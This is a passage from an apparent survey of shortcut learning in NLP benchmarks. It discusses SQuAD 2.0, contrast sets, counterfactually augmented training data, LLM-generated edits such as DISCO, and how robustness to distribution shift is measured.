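Lai and colleagues used these pairs to vary the share of shortcut questions in the training data while keeping the topics and the total number of questions almost the same. They trained BiDAF and BERT with shares from 0% to 90%. On QWM-Para, BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in the training data to 55% with 90%. Its score on shortcut test questions changed little. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same trend, and so did both models on SpM-Para.

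Lai and colleagues also trained BERT on each version separately. On QWM-Para, it needed about 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90% on the shortcut questions it was learning from, and about 350 on the challenging ones. They then limited how many units in BERT's last layer could contribute to the answer. It reached 91% on the shortcut questions with 96 units and needed 384 for the challenging ones.

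When trained on a mix of shortcut and challenging questions, both models improved faster on the shortcut ones, and the gap widened early in training. For BiDAF on QWM-Para, with 10% shortcut questions, the gap reached 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the challenging questions. With 90% shortcut questions, its score on the challenging ones changed little over the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues' explanation is that training reduces the total error in whatever way is easiest at each step. Once the shortcut works for most of the training questions, the few that remain contribute too little error to push the model towards a better rule.

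The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that models did worse on paraphrases because they had fewer challenging questions to learn from. The total number of training questions was fixed, so a training set with 90% shortcut questions had only a tenth as many challenging questions as a set with none. Training on only those challenging questions would help separate the two effects.

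The shortcut versions are also easier for a model that does understand the text. In QWM-Para they have fewer possible answers, and in SpM-Para they have two sentences that give the right answer. Some gap in scores between the versions would be normal even without a shortcut. The measure is also slightly noisy. In a sample of 36 answerable challenging questions, Lai and colleagues found that 30 required recognising a paraphrase.

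### Unanswerable questions

In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in its passage. A model therefore only has to find the most suitable span, without deciding whether it answers the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, consider this one of the root causes of SQuAD's shortcuts. They created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer and that a model has to decline to answer.

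Unanswerable questions are easy to spot if they have nothing to do with the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that mention things in the passage and have a plausible wrong answer there. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", matching words and answer types leads to the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is wrong.

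The best of the three systems tested had an F1 of 85.8% on the original SQuAD and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0. Human F1 was 91.2% on the original and 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a system that never answered would score 48.9%. The human scores are not quite comparable, because the original used one person's answers and SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote among several people, but this difference can't explain the systems' much larger drop.

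The best system had more trouble with unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers than with ones generated automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues generated questions either by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article or by changing names and numbers and replacing words with their opposites. The system scored 83.0% and 89.6% on data with these questions, but only 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where workers wrote the unanswerable questions. When systems wrongly answered one of the workers' questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the worker had marked.

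SQuAD 2.0 made type and word matching less useful, but it may also have introduced new artefacts. Writers often made a question unanswerable by changing a name, number or date (21% of a sample of 100), using an opposite (20%), or adding or removing a negation (9%). Some of these edits may leave wording that is typical of unanswerable questions, much as "not" was typical of contradictions in SNLI. A model that receives only the question might use such wording to predict that the question is unanswerable, which could help explain the high question-only scores on SQuAD 2.0 mentioned earlier.

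Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also seem to have learned to treat some negations in the passage as a sign that the answer is missing. Ho and colleagues describe a later attack that uses negation in the passage to make these models reject questions they should answer, which sharply reduced their performance.

These experiments used models trained on the benchmark's own questions, and nearly all of the models predate 2021. An LLM that receives a passage in a prompt has not necessarily learned from SQuAD that an answer always exists. BiDAF's failure on AddSent is therefore weak evidence about how easily a distracting passage would mislead a 2026 LLM. AddOneSent could be applied to an LLM without change because it chooses a sentence without using the model's output, but the test would need new passages and questions to rule out contamination.

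## Small edits that change the correct answer

Crowdworkers often made a SQuAD question unanswerable by changing a single name or number. Researchers also use small edits like these to test and train models. A contrast set is a group of test examples made by slightly editing one original, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set extended with minimally edited copies of its examples, each with a different label. The copies are called "counterfactual" because they show what the text would have looked like if its label had been different.

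Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected the NLI edit below for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) wrote the other two for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*.

| Task | What stays the same | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Hypothesis: "He is fishing" | Premise: an Indian man stands on the bank of a river (neutral) | Premise: he stands there "with only a camera" (contradiction) |
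| Reading comprehension | A passage saying that Deion Sanders took part in the 1992 World Series, a baseball championship | "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" (no) | "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?" (yes) |
| Sentiment | A viewer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper" | The viewer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" (negative) | The viewer was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy by the end" (positive) |

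A shortcut fails on such a pair when its cue is in the part that stays the same. Both NLI pairs have the hypothesis "He is fishing", so a hypothesis-only rule gives them the same label and gets at most one right. The word overlap rule also gets at most one right, because neither premise shares a word with the hypothesis. In the second example, a model that answers "yes" whenever a question closely matches the passage gets the original question wrong. In the film review, a model that relies on the word "bad" labels both versions negative.

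A model that relies on a shortcut can still label an edited example correctly if the edit removes the cue. One crowdworker changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A rule that associates "no" with contradiction and everything else with entailment labels both versions correctly. Similarly, a program that only counts positive and negative words could label both versions of the film review correctly, because the edit replaced "sick" with "happy".

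Unlike these edits, paraphrases keep the correct answer the same, so they test for the oversensitivity described earlier for reading comprehension. On a yes-or-no task, a model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes could do well on edited pairs without understanding either version, but it would fail on paraphrases.

### Contrast sets and the consistency score

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them an NLI dataset. Researchers who knew the datasets well, and in most cases had created them, wrote the edits. They did so without checking a model's answers, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

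For each dataset, they used the original training data to train a model that performed at or near the best published level. The table gives each model's scores on the original and edited test examples. The last two columns show the consistency score, explained below, and the average group size, including the original example.

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
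| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 2.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| DROP | questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| Quoref | questions that need a pronoun resolved | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| ROPES | applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 2.0 |
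| MC-TACO | plausible times and durations | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| MATRES | which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| UD English | what a phrase such as "with great urgency" modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 2.0 |

The drops range from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. The metrics differ (F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO), so the rows are not directly comparable.

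To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues themselves answered at least 100 originals and as many edited versions from each of four datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their scores on the edited versions were lower by 0.4 points for IMDb, 1.2 for PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 for ROPES and 6.8 for Quoref. The models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points respectively. Greater difficulty therefore explains little of the models' drop on IMDb but could account for a good part of it on Quoref.

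The DROP results suggest that the model uses the order in which a question mentions events as a shortcut. In the original data, questions about the order of events usually mention them in the same order as the passage. The model's F1 was 47.3% on edits that rearranged events and 67.5% on edits that added a reasoning step. If difficulty were the main problem, the extra steps would probably have lowered F1 more than the rearrangements did. The comparison covers only 100 edited questions, 25 of which had events rearranged.

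Accuracy counts each example separately, whereas the consistency score counts a group as correct only if the model gets every member right. Suppose a test has four groups of three examples and a model makes three mistakes. Its accuracy is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If all three mistakes are in one group, its consistency is also 75%, but if they are in three different groups, it is 25%.

Larger groups make a high score harder to reach by luck. If a model guesses between two equally likely answers, its chance of getting a whole group of *n* examples right is (1/2)^*n*, which is 25% for two examples, 12.5% for three and 1.6% for six. For a pair of NLI examples with three possible labels, it is (1/3)², or 11%. A consistency of 59.0% on BoolQ is therefore a much better result than the same score on IMDb, where the groups are smaller.

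Consistency can also fall below the level of guessing. A model that gives the same answer to both members of a pair never gets the pair right if the correct answers differ. The UD English parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, scored 17.3%, while guessing between the two plausible attachments would give 25%. Together with its accuracies of 64.7% and 46.0% on the two versions, this implies that it chose the same attachment for both about three quarters of the time. According to Gardner and colleagues, the parser seems to tend to choose one attachment for a given set of words, whatever follows the preposition.

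A high consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one because, as Gardner and colleagues note, no group can contain every possible edit. A model may pass and still fail on edits nobody thought of. The score also depends on who writes the edits. BERT scored 84.2% on the researchers' edits of IMDb reviews, about four points below the 88.3% that Kaushik and colleagues report for BERT on crowdworkers' edits, although the two models did about equally well on the original reviews.

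### Training on edited examples

Kaushik and colleagues used edited examples for training as well as testing. They asked crowdworkers to revise IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The resulting dataset has 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

For NLI, workers took SNLI pairs and rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, then did the same for each premise. Other workers checked the labels. The training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

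The table shows how accurately each model classifies sentiment in the original reviews and in the edited ones. The SVM is a linear classifier that gives each word a weight, and the Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes the words in sequence.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
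| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

Training on edited reviews alone was no cure, since the SVM then did badly on the originals. This is what one would expect if it had relied on words that the workers left alone. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror", of which 70 are negative and 30 positive. After editing, 70 are positive and 30 negative, and all of them still contain "horror". Either set teaches the classifier a misleading rule, but the combined set has 100 reviews of each kind. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear models trained on only one of the sets gave large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", and that these words stopped predicting the label once the sets were combined. (A later section covers the theory of when edits remove a correlation.)

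BERT's accuracy fell far less than the SVM's on edited reviews, even without training on them. A BERT classifier could tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, so a model trained on edited reviews may do well on new edited reviews partly because it has learned how the workers edit.

On NLI, BERT had more trouble with edited examples:

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
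|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edited premises are the stricter test because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. A hypothesis-only classifier that gets the original pair right must get both edited premises wrong. If it gets the original wrong, its answer is correct for exactly one of the two. Kaushik and colleagues report that a Bi-LSTM trained on all of SNLI's hypotheses scored 69.0% on the originals. It should therefore score (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%, on the edited premises, and it scored 15.4%. BERT scored 54.3% after training on the same number of full pairs, so it was making considerable use of the premise.

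Adding edited pairs to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on edited premises by 20 points compared with training on the same number of original pairs, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI by 4.3 points. As with the reviews, the gain may come partly from BERT learning patterns in the workers' edits.

### Accuracy on text from other sources

Kaushik and colleagues ran a fairer test of their sentiment models on text that the editors never touched, using Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. They compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited. Across five models and three sources, the half-edited set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. The Bi-LSTM gained the most, rising from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews.

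Later studies found that NLI models benefited less. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the NLI edits and their originals with RoBERTa trained on equally large samples of SNLI. They drew five such samples and trained the model 20 times on each training set. The edits brought no advantage on MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text than SNLI. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help compared with training on the originals alone, but it also gave the model nearly five times as many examples.

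Huang and colleagues also tested the models on MNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on these pairs when trained on the edits than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs or on the 1,700 originals. On most of their other challenge examples, training on the edits gave similar results to training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

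The next table adds results from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) and *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). All of these studies used the edits that Kaushik's team collected.

| Study | Task and test data | Model | Without edits | With edits | Equal training size |
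|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | sentiment, Amazon | BERT | 80.0% | 85.1% | yes |
| Kaushik and colleagues | sentiment, Twitter | BERT | 79.3% | 82.9% | yes |
| Kaushik and colleagues | sentiment, Yelp | BERT | 85.3% | 89.4% | yes |
| Fan and colleagues | sentiment, mean of SST-2, Amazon and Yelp | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 91.6% | no |
| Fan and colleagues | NLI, MNLI | RoBERTa | 67.9% | 71.0% | no |
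| Joshi and He | NLI, MNLI | BERT | 59.7% | 60.2% | yes |
| Joshi and He | NLI, MNLI | RoBERTa | 73.8% | 70.0% | yes |

In the two rows marked "no", the model trained without edits had fewer examples, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. Fan and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, and edited data usually gave better results, even on NLI. This conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues and of Joshi and He. The evidence that edited data helps is fairly strong for sentiment, but for NLI any benefit at equal size seems small and seems to depend on the model and training set-up.

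### Features that the edits leave out

The same kind of editing can help one task more than the other because the words left unchanged sometimes matter to the label. For example, a premise might be about a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis might be that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". Joshi and He point out that if the worker changes only the verb, the number is the same in both versions and no longer predicts the label. A model trained on many such pairs learns to ignore numbers, just as it learns to ignore "horror" in film reviews.

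Joshi and He analyse a linear model with two kinds of features. Robust features have the same relationship to the label in every dataset, while the relationship between spurious features and the label can change. If the edits reverse all the robust features, the best-fitting model gives the spurious ones a weight of zero. Robust features that the edits leave alone also get a weight of zero, because nothing in the combined data distinguishes them from spurious ones. Joshi and He prove that when the edits cover too few of the robust features, augmentation can make the model worse than no augmentation at all.

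Fan and colleagues derive a simple measure of this trade-off from a similar linear model. Let *e* be the squared weight of the robust features that the edits change, *u* that of the robust features they leave alone, and *s* that of the spurious features. The similarity of each model to the ideal one, measured as the cosine of the angle between their weights, is

original data: √[(*e* + *u*)/(*e* + *u* + *s*)]  augmented data: √[*e*/(*e* + *u*)]

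Suppose the robust features and the spurious features each have a total squared weight of 1. Without edits, the similarity is √(1/2), or 0.71. Edits that cover 80% of the robust weight raise it to 0.89, while edits that cover 30% lower it to 0.55. In this example, edits help only if they cover more than half of the robust weight. Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on relatively few features, so edits can cover most of them, whereas NLI depends on many. Real models are not linear and real features interact, so the formula illustrates the argument but can't be used to predict how much a given set of edits will help.

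Joshi and He tested the idea by sorting the NLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. One type, "word replacement", means replacing a few words with others of the same part of speech.

| Training data | Test: word replacement | Test: insertion | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
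| Word replacement edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertion edits | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped with new edits of the same type and hurt on the other types shown here. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but mixed in more types, accuracy on MNLI rose. They also found that the edits were better training data than ordinary SNLI pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. This would make sense if a small set of ordinary pairs contains few of the useful features, while a larger one contains many that the edits don't cover.

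The same experiment on BoolQ supports the account less clearly. Training on word replacement edits raised accuracy on insertion edits from 57.1% to 66.8% and on edits to numbers and quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%, but training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on word replacements. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on another, at least when the training set also contains thousands of unedited questions, as it did here.

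The edits strengthened an old artefact, and this, rather than poor coverage, explains the loss on hypotheses with "not". Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. Workers who had to turn a sentence into a contradiction often added a negation, as SNLI's first crowdworkers had done. On MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training data and 55.7% with edits. The edited data also had a stronger link between high word overlap and entailment.

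### Edits generated by a language model

If a lack of variety is the problem, relaxing the rule that edits must be as small as possible should help, since larger edits can be more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to sentiment examples. Adding the edited examples to the training data improved accuracy on both the original kind of text and text from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than human-edited examples.

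Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, generated varied edits for NLI with GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, in four steps:

1. They selected SNLI pairs that are hard to classify, and a program split each premise into phrases.
2. GPT-3 replaced one phrase at a time, with an instruction to make the pair fit a new label.
3. A filter removed results that copied from the prompt, shared too many words with the hypothesis or used negation as an easy way to change the label.
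4. A second model, already trained for NLI, estimated the probability of the new label before and after the edit. The program kept edits that raised it by a large margin.

The procedure depends on a model that can already do the task fairly well, which is why Gardner and colleagues had advised writing such edits by hand. In a check of 510 examples, human raters gave the intended label to 83.1% of DISCO's edits and 82.6% of the crowdworkers'. DISCO's edits were also much less repetitive, scoring 0.23 on a measure of shared wording between examples, compared with 0.79 for the crowdworkers'.

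The next table compares four training sets for RoBERTa-large. "MNLI-hard" contains MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the stress test includes distracting phrases and spelling errors. The last column gives a consistency score, the share of hard SNLI examples for which the model labelled both the original and a GPT-3 edit correctly, according to human raters. Guessing would score about 11%.

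| Training data | Examples | MNLI-hard (matched) | Stress test | HANS | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sample | 100,000 | 78.0% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 51.1% |
| SNLI sample and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0% | 71.3% | 65.5% | 54.1% |
| SNLI sample and DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 60.3% |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.2% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 63.1% |

The second and third rows don't allow a fair comparison of human and generated edits, because DISCO added almost eight times as many examples. In the last row, training on DISCO alone gave higher scores on every test in the table than training on the SNLI sample, even with 25,000 fewer examples, so the size of the training set can't explain DISCO's advantage over unedited data.

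Variety is a plausible explanation, and the results fit what Joshi and He would predict, but DISCO differs from the crowdworkers' edits in several other ways. It starts from SNLI pairs chosen for their difficulty, edits only premises, and filters out two known artefacts. By selecting examples, the model in the fourth step may also transfer some of what it learned about NLI. Training on equal numbers of human and DISCO edits of the same original pairs would distinguish between some of these explanations.

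Even DISCO's edits do little against the overlap rule, raising accuracy on HANS by only about four points. A model trained on WANLI, a dataset of about 100,000 new pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, scored 89.4% on HANS without any edits. But it scored 56.5% on the stress test, lower than the model trained on the SNLI sample. Adding DISCO to WANLI raised the stress test score to 68.6% and lowered the HANS score slightly, to 87.4%.

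## Tests on data from another source

Researchers can also test a model on data for the same task from another source, such as a different genre, website or group of annotators. This change is a natural shift if nobody has altered the examples to mislead the model. HANS, by contrast, is a challenge set built to make one known shortcut fail. A natural shift better shows how a model will do on ordinary text, but a lower score is harder to explain because it can have several causes.

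| Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The new data lack an artefact or reverse it | In SNLI, the word "cat" is a sign of contradiction. On captions of cat photos, it would mislead a model that relies on it. |
| The new text is harder | A transcript of a telephone call may have false starts and missing context that also confuse people. |
| The labelling convention has changed | Two dogs walk slowly through a park in one sentence and run quickly in the other. The SICK dataset labels this pair neutral, while SNLI's convention would make it a contradiction. |
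| The vocabulary is new | A model trained on photo captions has had little practice with the language of government reports. |

Only a lost or reversed artefact points to a shortcut, and two existing datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once.

### One procedure applied to four sources

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) closely followed the procedure that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used for SQuAD, but with new text. They gave crowdworkers the same instructions and used passages of matching length. They built four test sets from new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions. They then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four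 sets.

| New test set | Average loss, models (F1) | Loss, people (F1) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The losses are relative to the original SQuAD test. The last two columns describe a straight line fitted to the models' new scores against their SQuAD scores. The slope is the number of points a model tends to gain on the new set for each extra point on SQuAD, and R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

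The new Wikipedia set checks both the collection procedure and SQuAD itself. Researchers had compared models on the same SQuAD test questions for almost four years, which could have favoured models that happened to suit those questions. If so, the newest models should have lost the most on fresh Wikipedia questions, but the losses were small for all models. The larger losses on Reddit and Amazon therefore come from the change of text, not from how the team collected the questions.

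To find out whether the questions were simply harder, some of the researchers answered about 1,000 from each test set, after practising on 500 SQuAD training questions. They scored 95.1% on the original SQuAD and 92.1% on the Amazon set. XLNet, the best model on the leaderboard, also scored 95.1% on SQuAD but only 81.7% on the Amazon set, so harder questions can't be the whole cause of the drop. The researchers also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the original SQuAD, so the change from Wikipedia to Amazon seems to have barely affected them. Some features of the text, such as informal spelling, might still be harder for a model than for a person.

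Miller and colleagues tested several other explanations by reweighting the original scores to match the mix of questions in the new data. For example, suppose a model scores 90% on questions answered by a date and 70% on all others. If the share of date questions falls from half to a fifth, that change alone should lower its overall score from 80% to 74%. On the Reddit set, reweighting by answer type predicted an average loss of 2 to 3 points. Reweighting by the difference in grammatical structure between the question and the answer sentence predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the type of reasoning required predicted almost none. The actual loss was 14.0 points, most of which remains unexplained.

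The loss of an artefact doesn't obviously explain it either. The workers wrote their questions with the passage in view, as SQuAD's had done, so word matching probably still works on many of the questions, though it may work on somewhat fewer than before. In samples of 192 questions, the share that needed world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the answer sentence's was 8.3% in SQuAD, 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon.

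Miller and colleagues also ran the leaderboard models on AddSent, Jia and Liang's test, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. Scores again tended to rise with SQuAD scores, but R² was only 0.73, so two models with the same SQuAD score were likely to differ more on AddSent than on any of the new test sets. A test aimed at a particular weakness can distinguish models that score alike on both the benchmark and naturally shifted data.

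### Effective robustness

Since old and new scores rise together, the drop between them is a poor measure of robustness. With a slope of 1.36, a method that adds 5 points on SQuAD should add 6.8 on the Amazon set. The drop would shrink by 1.8 points even if the method did nothing specifically for robustness.

Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers first used it for image classifiers, and it measures how far a model lies above or below the fitted line:

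effective robustness = score on the new data − score that the line predicts from the original test

Suppose the line is 1.4 × (SQuAD score) − 50. A model that scores 90 on SQuAD and 76 on the new data is on the line, so its effective robustness is 0. Another model scores 75 and 65. The line predicts 55, so its effective robustness is 10, although it does worse on the new data than the first model. The value can also be negative, as with XLNet, which lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* set, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores.

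Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the original test and 15 other question answering datasets as the new data, including the four from Miller and colleagues. They fitted the baseline to models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training data, and rescaled the scores with the function log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] because a straight line fits poorly near 100%.

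Most of the fine-tuned models followed the same trend between SQuAD score and performance on the other datasets. Among models with similar SQuAD scores, architecture and number of parameters made little difference. Models that had not trained on SQuAD did clearly better on the other datasets than the trend predicted, whether they received only an instruction (zero-shot) or a prompt with a few solved examples (in-context learning). The best in-context model did about as well on the other datasets as the model with the highest SQuAD score, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

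The advantage did not extend to every dataset. On SearchQA, which combines quiz questions with text from search results, most zero-shot and in-context models were no more robust than the fine-tuned ones. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once their SQuAD score passed about 70%, so a single straight line did not fit the relationship between the two scores.

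Fine-tuning may make models less robust by teaching them habits that are specific to SQuAD. Consistent with this, Awadalla and colleagues found that the robustness of GPT-type models, relative to their SQuAD score, fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Some of these habits may be shortcuts, but others could be harmless conventions, such as how much of a phrase to include in an answer. A model that never learned these conventions gets no benefit from them on SQuAD, so it has less to lose on other datasets. Effective robustness does not distinguish shortcuts from harmless conventions.

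### Moving between NLI datasets

Switching to another NLI dataset often also changes what the labels mean. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, on MNLI and on both together, then tested them on each other's data and on SICK. Of the three models shown below, BiLSTM-max encodes each sentence separately, while ESIM and BERT compare the two sentences word by word.

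| Training data | Test data | BiLSTM-max | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 55.7% | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| MNLI | MNLI | 73.1% | 76.8% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 63.8% | 66.4% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | SICK | 54.1% | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| SNLI and MNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 54.5% | 59.1% |

Always choosing SICK's most common label would score about 57%, which the models barely matched even after training on both of the larger datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models of the time failed to capture the meaning of NLI in a way that carries over between datasets.

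The SICK results are weak evidence for this conclusion because SICK's definition of contradiction seems narrower than SNLI's. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the second describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction", which is correct if both sentences describe the same photo. SICK's label is "neutral", since the sentences could be about different children.

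SICK does not apply the narrower definition consistently. It labels a pair about a blond child and a dark-haired child on a slide as a contradiction, although the sentences could also describe two different children. A model can't get both pairs right by learning either definition.

Some of BERT's answers are wrong under any definition of the labels. It answered "neutral" for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which contradict each other. It also answered "contradiction" for a sentence about a man being knocked off a horse and one about someone falling off a horse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list a small random selection of errors without counting how many there are of each type, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the labels.

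SNLI and MNLI allow a fairer comparison because their workers followed very similar instructions. BERT did much better than the other models when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, but it still lost accuracy in both directions.

### Which score to compare with

The size of BERT's drop depends on the score it is compared with. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of drop, each calculated by subtracting the model's score on the new data, or target, from a different reference score.

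- The source drop uses the score of a model trained and tested on the original data.
- The target drop uses the score of a model trained and tested on the new data.

Suppose a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on a new kind, while a model trained on the new kind scores only 70 there. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15, and the target drop is 70 − 75 = −5. The first model does better on the new text than the model trained for it, so the source drop is large because the new text is harder rather than because the model transfers badly. In general, the source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two reference scores, here 90 − 70 = 20.

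A target drop can be negative, meaning that a model does better when trained on a different kind of text from the one it is tested on. Calderon and colleagues suggest a comparison with mathematics problems. A model trained only on advanced problems may fail to learn the basics, and so miss the easy questions in an advanced test. Chance variation can also make the drop negative when the two kinds of text are similar.

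The BERT results from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis illustrate how much the choice matters:

| Shift | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | 90.4 − 75.5 = 14.9 | 84.0 − 75.5 = 8.5 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 84.0 − 80.4 = 3.6 | 90.4 − 80.4 = 10.0 |

Measured by the source drop, BERT is far more robust when trained on MNLI's many genres than on SNLI's captions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the results as evidence that varied genres help. Measured by the target drop, however, the MNLI-trained model does slightly worse, and the same reversal occurs for all six models. SNLI is easier than MNLI, so the source drop understates the loss when a model trained on MNLI is tested on SNLI and overstates it in the other direction.

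Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven tasks. For NLI, they treated five MNLI genres as separate domains, and for reading comprehension, they divided SQuAD 2.0 into six topics. They collected the same amount of training data for each domain, so every domain could serve as source and target. The average losses on these two tasks were small. DeBERTa-large scored 90.4% on NLI within a genre and 88.9% across genres, while RoBERTa-large lost 0.3 points between SQuAD topics. Such shifts are milder than a change of dataset because the annotation procedure stays the same. Losses were larger on other tasks, and both models lost over 20 points on average when judging opinions about particular aspects of a product or service.

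A large source drop usually meant that the new domain was harder. In the fine-tuned NLI models, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target drops. Some of this follows from the definition of the source drop, which includes the difference in difficulty. More informatively, a model's score in a new domain had a correlation of 0.82 with the score of a model trained there, and −0.28 with its own score in the domain it was trained on. The difficulty of new text is therefore a better predictor of a model's score on it than the model's score on the old text.

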